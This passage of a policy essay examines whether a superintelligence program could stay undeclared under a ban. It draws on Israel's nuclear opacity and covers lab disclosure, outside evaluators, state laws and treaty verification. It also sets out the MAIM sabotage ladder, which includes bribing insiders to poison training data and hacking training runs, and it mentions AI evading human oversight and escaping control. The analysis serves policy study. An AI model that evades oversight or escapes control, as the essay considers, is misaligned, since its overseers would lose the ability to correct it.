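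Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2" as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2, but that employees were using it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. This explanation is believable, but a company that intended to build superintelligence quietly could give the same one.

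The companies advertise their unreleased models through results. Besides Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mills mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. The proofs showed readers that each company had a model able to do such work, but not how large the model was, what it had cost to train or what else it could do.

Some people in the industry would make this arrangement permanent. The companies have struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to release, so one option under discussion, Mills reports, is to keep those models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. If a norm later made it damaging to own such a model, a company could stop mentioning it and keep selling what it produced, and customers and rivals would infer that the model still existed.

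For now, these firms would lose influence as well as sales if they stayed silent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises safety standards across the industry by example. He argues, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, but it can hardly set an example if nobody knows what it has built.

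### Investors and staff

Companies that raise money from the public have to describe themselves to investors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and Axios described them as trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked that month, warned prospective investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic has since gone public, while OpenAI has delayed its sale.

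Securities law would restrict a company's denials more than its silence. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a company's denial of merger talks could mislead investors. It added that silence does not mislead unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. A prospectus must, among other things, describe the main risks, but a general warning may satisfy much of that duty without identifying any particular model. A company that raises money privately can tell its investors more in confidence and the public less. Investors make it hard for a firm to hide a large program altogether, since someone has to approve the spending, but they could probably accept "neither confirm nor deny" if the returns were good.

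Staff are a more serious obstacle. The people who spoke to Mills included employees who feared that executives would put profits before safety, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models. Such people could talk to a reporter and go back to work, without the escape plan a defector needs.

A researcher who passed sensitive information to a reporter or an outside evaluator could lose their job. The company could say it dismissed the researcher for breaking its confidentiality rules, while the researcher could argue that the real reason was an unwelcome warning about safety.

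Outsiders could not judge who was right without seeing what the researcher had shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts might be true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing what they believe is safety work. For an undeclared program, the effect on the remaining staff would matter more than who was right. A company that could enforce strict information rules would have a lawful way to discourage leaks, although losing a job is a much weaker deterrent than Mordechai Vanunu's 18-year sentence.

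### What outside evaluators can see and say

METR is the nearest thing the industry has to an inspector, and its access has grown quickly. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR staff member described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The evaluators had to plan their questions in advance and show that each was obviously connected to the risk they were studying. They could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

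In October METR published a review of the section on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text. Mowshowitz's summary was that the review questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

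Evaluators who read the internal version of a company's report can learn things that the public cannot. If the company left examples of failed monitoring out of the public version, readers would think better of the monitoring than the evaluators did, even though nobody had published a false statement. If the company could also redact the evaluators' review, the evaluators might be able to warn the public about the difference but not show the evidence.

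On 15 October Anthropic announced much closer access for six METR staff. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access") that they received company hardware, desks and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

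That reason would be stronger under a ban, when publishing a company's methods might help a hidden program elsewhere. A company with something to hide could also use it as an excuse. Still, METR is in a better position than the Americans who toured Dimona and saw only what Israel chose to show them. METR can examine internal systems, state its conclusions and disclose that evidence is missing. A company trying to build superintelligence would find it hard to keep the program undeclared while working with evaluators of this kind. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a company that expected an unwelcome conclusion could decline to renew it.

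### What the law requires for internal models

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and none forbids building superintelligence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the most disclosure about models that a company never releases. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must explain in a published framework how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another schedule they set with the office.

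The public learns much less. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to outsiders, and the summaries it gives the state are confidential. It may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, as long as it describes the redactions and gives its reasons. California officials could therefore know a good deal about an internal model that the company had never mentioned in public.

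SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so, as under securities law, a flat denial is riskier for a company than a refusal to comment. The law requires companies to keep the promises in their frameworks but lets them decide most of what those frameworks contain, so it does little about internal models if the companies promise little. Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

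New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under either law, a developer might have to report an accident involving an internal model if it was serious enough, so officials are more likely to learn about such a model from an incident report than from a disclosure of the model itself.

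Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day and, unlike the other two, requires independent audits. Large frontier developers will have to undergo them annually from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors check companies against their own frameworks, they should have to examine any commitments in them about internal use. An annual audit would also create a recurring deadline, like the one that ended the silence about Pakistan's bomb.

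SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to an employee who goes to a newspaper or a private evaluator. An employee who wants that protection can therefore report outside the company only to a government, which can decide whether to tell anyone else.

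### Programs that a government runs or protects

A government program would escape most of these pressures. It would have no shareholders, and its budget could be secret. Its evaluators would need security clearances, and its staff could go to prison for talking. State disclosure laws would not apply to a federal laboratory. Existing classification rules would also let officials refuse to discuss the program, as American officials do with Israel's arsenal, without explaining why this subject in particular was secret.

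Most governments lack the people and chips needed to build superintelligence. In the United States, private companies have most of both, so a government that wanted superintelligence would probably work through one of them. Such cooperation has begun for ordinary AI. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks hours after the Defense Department had stopped using Anthropic's Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Neither the agreement nor the punishment involved superintelligence, but they suggest that a government can reward a cooperative firm and hurt a reluctant one, and that if one company refuses a job, another may take it.

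Current American policy leaves the companies a good deal of discretion. At the end of September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as formalizing self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. There is currently no norm for the accord to shield anyone from. But if one took hold, a president who wanted an American firm to continue could leave the accord in place and ask for nothing more.

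An undeclared program could last longest inside a company that its own government protected. The company's real business would explain its data centers, and the government could classify any work that the business did not explain. If foreign diplomats asked about the program, the company might say that it could not discuss government contracts, and the government might say that it did not comment on private companies. The State Department similarly referred members of Congress to Israel in 2026 for information about Israel's weapons.

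The weakness of this arrangement is that the firm and the government could come to want different things. The firm would still have competitors to outdo, researchers to recruit and perhaps shares to sell, and each would tempt it to hint at what it had. Its researchers would get offers from rivals and could leave, taking at least a rough idea of what the classified project was for. Israel's nuclear scientists had few other places to go, and they worked for a state that had decided to say nothing. For an American AI company's program to stay undeclared, both the company and its government would have to keep wanting silence.

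## Would governments confront an undeclared program, and what would happen to the norm?

A superintelligence program could stay undeclared for long only if other governments chose to leave it alone. They left Israel's arsenal alone only partly because Israel kept silent about it. The United States, Israel's patron, had the means to punish it but good reasons not to. Israel's leaders regarded the bomb as a last resort and did not use it to make demands, and neighbouring states resented the arsenal but could coexist with it. A superintelligence program might lack some or all of these advantages, depending on who ran it.

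### A patron with leverage and reasons not to use it

An American AI company's nearest equivalent to a patron is the US government, which has more power over it than Nixon had over Israel. Officials can search its offices, cancel its contracts and prosecute its executives, but they would also have strong reasons to hold back. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). An administration that moved against one of them would worry about investment, share prices and handing China the lead. Nixon would not withhold fifty fighter aircraft from Israel in 1969, even though they mattered far less to the American economy than these companies do now.

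The spending figure probably makes the companies look harder to confront than they would be. It covers a whole industry, and most of the chips would still have lawful uses under a ban. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models in monitored data centers, so a president could stop one company's superintelligence work without closing its business. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both with only financial and physical limits. As long as the superpowers are racing, Washington has a reason to excuse the companies, so a president might not want to stop them.

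A program run by the American or Chinese government would have no patron to restrain it. Only its main rival would have much leverage over it, and the United States has already used a good deal of its leverage over China by restricting chip sales. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (November 2026) reported analysts' concern that new curbs on AI chips would test a fragile détente. Each new restriction leaves the United States with less to threaten, as it found with Pakistan in the 1990s.

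An American ally would come closest to Israel's position. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is a wealthy partner that wants very large data centers and relies on American chips to fill them. Washington could stop the supply, but chips already delivered would keep working for several years. Washington would also worry about losing the customer. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that traditional partners were growing uneasy about relying on American technology, and that China could eventually offer them an alternative. An ally would therefore have some bargaining power, as Israel did.

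China's partners would depend on it even more, because it has few advanced chips to spare. China might still tolerate a partner's program. It has long disliked North Korea's nuclear weapons but has never used its full economic leverage to remove them, and it seems to fear the collapse of the North Korean government more than the weapons.

### A capability held for the last resort

A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while sitting unused in a bunker for fifty years, but a superintelligence is useful only when it runs. A company would want it to do research and design products, and a government would want it for intelligence, hacking and weapons design. Even an owner who meant to keep it for emergencies would have to train and test it, and people who fear losing control of such a system think the danger begins during training and testing.

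The owner of a superintelligence could promise restraint, but Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks an American promise would reassure China only a little, because it is hard to see what could hold the United States to its word once it had overwhelming superiority. The United States could build the promise into the AI itself, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create a system without that safeguard. But Delaney adds that the United States might be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly. Israel's neighbours did not have to trust Israel to the same degree, because an Israeli bomb could destroy Cairo but could not let Israel govern Egypt or permanently prevent Egypt from catching up.

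Some analysts think that superintelligence would be less decisive than this comparison implies. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, argues in an August report (CNAS, 2026) that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically bring dominance. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. A state that had it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail.

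In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND, the political scientist James Fearon makes a related argument for expecting nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, in an operation it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random and keep its command systems off any network.

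If Fearon is right, Russia and China could live with an American superintelligence more easily than they might expect. His argument offers little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons, and none if the builders lose control of the system. It also concerns what superintelligence could do, but governments would act on what they believed it could do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

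A small ally surrounded by enemies could say more plausibly than any other possible owner that it wanted superintelligence only for its own survival, as Israel said privately of the bomb. But if the system worked, the country might not remain a small power for long, and its neighbours and patron would know that.

### Rivals who could live with it

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI as a shared danger but have not agreed to stop anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the first step in September 2026. On 19 November, the two leaders took opposite positions on international rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as the blogger jacquesthibs recounts in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). China's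 record of their meeting gave few details.

Chinese leaders may not yet see superintelligence as an intolerable threat. That same week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and Chinese companies talk freely about AI that trains its successors. To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to have come to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If officials in Beijing think the same way, they might tolerate an American program for some time because they do not expect it to succeed. Their tolerance could end abruptly when it started to succeed.

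Beijing would have little reason to treat an American company's program differently from the American government's, since Washington could take over the company or its system. A company could therefore be a target for foreign governments even if its own government left it alone. An ally's program would be the easiest to confront, because it would hurt both the United States and China, and most allies could not threaten serious retaliation. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria even though both countries had powerful friends.

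### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that any great power would let a rival take a decisive lead. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems to pose an unacceptable risk, and think the prospect of sabotage could deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked, but under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards.

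The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying. It could then bribe an insider to tamper with the training data, or hack the training process to make the model worse. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that each understands what an attack means and when it would stop. They also want data centers built far from cities. They hope states could eventually use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a rival's work and report only whether it broke the rules.

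American analysts now discuss such attacks in public. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes, who writes that a country that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also argues that AGI would not bring automatic dominance, so a government could read the same report as a reason to wait.

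A policy of neither confirming nor denying would do little to protect a program from sabotage. Israel's silence worked because the consequences Washington feared depended on public knowledge, but a saboteur can act on private knowledge. Delaney notes that if the US government expected China to attack and expected to have to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not "visibly". MAIM would therefore give states a reason to conceal a program altogether, which is much harder than declining to discuss it.

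Silence could still be useful after an attack. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 but did not admit responsibility until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. President Bashar al-Assad was under less pressure to retaliate because neither government had publicly described what happened. A state that lost a secret training run to a foreign cyberattack might likewise prefer to blame a technical fault. The two governments could then avoid a war, but nobody else would learn that one had broken the norm and the other had enforced it.

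Critics also doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state. If sabotage only destroys the project, a state that tries and fails may end up little worse off than one that never tried. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research, and refusing to negotiate while it did so would give others good evidence of its intentions. This reply is strongest for a state that needs large, exposed facilities, since a government that had hidden its chips before anyone began counting them would have less to protect.

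### Can rivals see enough?

MAIM depends on a state noticing a dangerous project in time to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the assumption behind this, which is that outsiders can watch for some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt it:

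- The number of chips and data centers is a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms and data can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1, which cost relatively little to develop, took American officials by surprise.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before an intelligence agency has understood them.
- Many companies work on AI, at many sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying can itself make a conflict worse, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it too.

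Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack a harmless project, or overlook a new kind of model and let China get superintelligence first. A state that feared attack could also spread false information to make itself look further behind than it was.

The stakes make this worse, as a simple calculation shows. Let *L* be what a government would lose if a rival's bid succeeded, *K* what it would expect to lose by attacking, including from retaliation, and *p* the probability that a suspicious data center is part of such a bid. If an attack always works and the government minimises its expected loss, it attacks when *p* × *L* exceeds *K*. If *L* is ten times *K*, it attacks whenever *p* is above 10%. At that threshold, about nine attacks in ten would hit a harmless data center. If attacks work only half the time, the threshold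 rises to 20%, at which about four attacks in five would still be mistakes.

By the end of 1969, American officials were nearly certain that Israel had nuclear weapons, but they thought confronting Israel would do more harm than tolerating the weapons. A government might attack a superintelligence program on much weaker evidence, because it would expect to lose much more by waiting.

In reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances would make conflict more likely, but say these dangers come with any race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also think the crucial stage would be slow enough to notice. They would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without humans, and most projections they know of put months or years between that point and superintelligence. Large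 data centers are also hard to hide, and most AI companies guard their secrets badly.

They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. Where communication fails, they argue, a state can use minor sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

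The reply is persuasive about who is to blame for the danger, but less so about whether MAIM would stop an undeclared program. A race may be hard to observe under any policy, but a policy of preventive attack relies on observation more than most. It is also risky for MAIM to depend on bad security at AI companies, because the companies have every reason to improve it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend inspections and other transparency measures partly for this reason, and those measures would make MAIM much more like the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

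Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work, taking China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. The estimate multiplies three judgements:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
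| All three | About 25% |

These are one analyst's judgements, but they help show where deterrence could fail. Delaney sees no clear red line and describes how the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step would justify an attack. If the program were undeclared, China would also have to recognise it in time. If the chance of that were 70%, the total probability would fall to about 18%. On these figures, a large state would have a fairly good chance of avoiding decisive sabotage. Some sabotage, or a war that began with it, would be more likely than decisive sabotage.

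### Prolonged ambiguity and the risk of miscalculation

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got. She builds on the security dilemma, Robert Jervis's account of how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another into arming. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were still very unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks AI could be worse because governments cannot count progress in code the way they count missiles.

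Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer than a slow one if rivals could follow its progress. She argues that companies could help governments adjust their expectations gradually by disclosing test results, the scale of training runs and basic information about their models, without publishing everything. She also hopes AGI itself would help leaders foresee how an adversary would react in a crisis.

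Her argument bears directly on opacity, although she does not discuss Israel. Uncertainty about Israel's arsenal did limited harm because the details hardly mattered. An Egyptian general would plan much the same way for 90 warheads as for 200. In a race to superintelligence, a rival six months from success would call for a very different response from one six years away. If the owner of a program refused to discuss it, others would not know how close it was to success, which is the fact that would matter most.

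The benefit of speed depends on how much danger it adds. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that ambiguity causes a war. The total risk is about 33% over 20 years and about 10% over five. Shortening the period from 20 years to five would reduce the total risk only if the yearly risk stayed below about 8%. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks hurry is the main danger, because companies and governments afraid of losing will neglect safety and security.

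They also disagree about how much time is left. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. AI's progress since then makes her estimate look too long. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, governments have little to gain by shortening it and more to gain from the openness that Kreps recommends, which they could adopt without speeding up.

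### What silence would do to the norm

In the nuclear case, silence helped the norm mainly by giving governments that suspected the truth a way to avoid responding. Silence would restrain far fewer of the states that matter most for superintelligence. Suppose that, of the ten states in the earlier illustration, each with a higher threshold than the last, States 1 to 3 have intelligence agencies good enough to detect every program. The other seven count only programs that someone has acknowledged. An outsider starts an undeclared superintelligence program. State 1 detects it and secretly starts its own. State 2 then knows of two programs and joins, and State 3 knows of three and joins too. Nobody has acknowledged any of these programs, so States 4 to 10 keep to the agreement.

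Stopping a nuclear cascade at three states would count as a success for the norm. Stopping the spread of superintelligence programs at three states would be little comfort, because the states with the best intelligence agencies are mostly the ones with the chips and researchers to build superintelligence. A single superintelligence could matter more than one more nuclear-armed state, because it might give its owner lasting dominance or escape human control.

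Silence could still do some good among the other seven. Many governments will never have the computing power for a serious bid, but they can host data centers, sell equipment, shelter researchers and vote for sanctions. A public violation by a great power would give them an excuse to stop cooperating. It might also persuade voters that the ban was a fiction and that their own country should join the race. An unacknowledged violation, even one that newspapers had reported, would let these governments say that nobody had openly rejected the rule.

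Compliance with a superintelligence norm might also be more fragile than compliance with the nuclear one. Most countries never wanted a bomb, so they gave up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a ban on superintelligence, every country with an AI industry would have to give up research that looked profitable. Companies and their governments would accept that only while they believed their competitors were doing the same. Private knowledge and industry gossip would then be enough to trigger Carnegie and Carson's pessimism mechanism, in which states lose faith in a rule when they learn that others break it.

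Governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation could also use the silence to delay. The United States declined to acknowledge Israel's arsenal for decades, and the nonproliferation norm survived. Governments might not have decades to decide what to do about a superintelligence program. Silence would probably preserve the norm best among the countries least able to break it, while the few capable countries prepared to do so.

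Some scholars would change what the norm covers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think traditional arms control suits AI badly because its military and civilian uses are so mixed. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. Members would then have less reason to hide lawful military work. But a cartel that let its members build ever stronger systems would repeat the inequality of the nuclear treaty, and countries outside it would have the same complaint that Egypt has about Israel.

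### Four rules for dealing with silence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided no way to deal with a state that stayed outside it and would not say whether it had nuclear weapons. An agreement on superintelligence could address this kind of silence in at least four ways.

| Rule | What an accuser must show | What silence leads to | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-declaration is a breach | That a training run or group of chips exists | A violation, whatever the chips were for | Nobody finds the chips, or nobody wants to announce a breach |
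| Yearly certification | Nothing, since someone must vouch for compliance | Benefits stop when nobody will sign | A friendly government keeps signing |
| Challenge inspection | Credible information about a site | A refusal that everyone involved can see | A powerful member blocks the inspection |
| Confidential disclosure | Nothing, if the owner cooperates | No penalty for public silence, provided inspectors know the truth | Those who read the reports keep a violation quiet |

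Treating non-declaration as a breach would avoid most of the argument that Rabin and Warnke had about "introducing" a weapon, because an accuser would not have to prove that anyone was building superintelligence. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies this approach to hardware, making any undeclared group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility a violation. Members would also promise not to deliberately hide things from one another's satellites. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) analyses a simpler deal, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance. Each could continue developing AI, but an undeclared run above that size would be a breach.

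Such a rule doesn't bind a country that never joined, and it works only when someone can detect a violation. A developer could split a training run among several companies or countries, or use a better algorithm to train a dangerous model while staying below the limit. The rule would catch careless laboratories along with dangerous ones. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on penalties that start small, such as extra inspections.

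**Yearly certification** would make it harder to put off a decision, as the Pressler amendment did for American aid to Pakistan. A government might have to certify every year that an ally had no forbidden program before it could sell that ally more chips. But under the amendment, presidents kept signing certifications for years, and each one gave Pakistan an official answer to its accusers. A year is also a long time in AI. At the speeds assumed earlier, half a million H100s could do about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in that time, roughly 6,000 times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a single run.

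The MIRI draft has a faster version of the same idea. If the agreement's technical body decides that it cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This can happen at any time of year, and technical staff make the decision instead of a president who needs the owner's help. But the rule covers only chips that the inspectors already know about.

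Challenge inspections would cover undeclared sites. Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspected another government would first ask it to explain. That government would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order an inspection. The host would then have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch it and search people and vehicles as they left.

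The deadline would create a dated event that calls for a response, which superintelligence otherwise lacks. Israel was able to hold off the Americans for years by choosing the date and length of each visit to Dimona. Under this rule, a government that was still delaying on the second day would have broken the agreement, and the whole council would see it.

But the deadline starts only after the Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, its companies or its allies. The draft would in effect give each country the choice Nixon had in 1969, whether to confront an undeclared program or tolerate it. A better rule might let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, though both countries would probably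 resist giving up their veto.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Suppose a country has 200 large industrial sites that could hide a data center, and one of them does. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 10% chance of finding it in a year. If intelligence narrowed the list to 40, the chance would be 50%. The limit is therefore tolerable only if spies and satellites can narrow the search.

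Governments would argue about any such number. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that no scientist had derived either figure. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would allow. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

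**Confidential disclosure** would come closest to the arrangement between Israel and the United States. An owner would tell inspectors everything but keep the program secret from the public. The MIRI draft already allows some of this for sensitive places such as military data centers, where inspectors could rely more on automated checks and less on physical inspection. Inspectors would pass on only what was relevant to the agreement. A government could then keep lawful secrets without alarming its rivals, and small countries would see no public violation to imitate.

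Governments might find even this much disclosure hard to accept, because a record of chip use that proves compliance can also reveal how fast a laboratory works and where its bottlenecks are. Inspectors would need to get the answer to their question without learning the secrets around it, and the owner would need to be able to check that they had done so. Daley calls this property "filterability". Nobody has shown that it would work against a determined state. As AI gets better at analysing data, the records will reveal more violations but also more secrets. Governments may therefore share less with inspectors, which would leave their rivals less sure of compliance and may lead them to demand more access.

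The MIRI draft makes the problem worse, because its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Anything a Chinese laboratory told the inspectors would therefore reach the US government. Other members would have no right to the same information. If both superpowers learned of a violation that neither wanted to expose, they could keep it from everyone else. Confidentiality should therefore protect an owner's lawful secrets but end when inspectors find a breach.

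Of the four measures, a duty to declare and challenge inspections would together do the most to prevent a silence like Israel's, provided that neither the suspect nor its patron could veto an inspection. Confidential disclosure would make this pair easier to accept. Yearly certification would add little unless the person signing had something to lose by being wrong.

Once a violation is found, the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council call for sanctions and demand that the violator surrender its chips. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The attacker would have to explain publicly, as soon as security permitted, which activities it had targeted and when it would stop. This would make the program public even if its owner never admitted to it. But the draft doesn't oblige members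 to act, so a government that preferred to leave an ally's program alone could read the inspectors' report and say nothing without breaking any rule.
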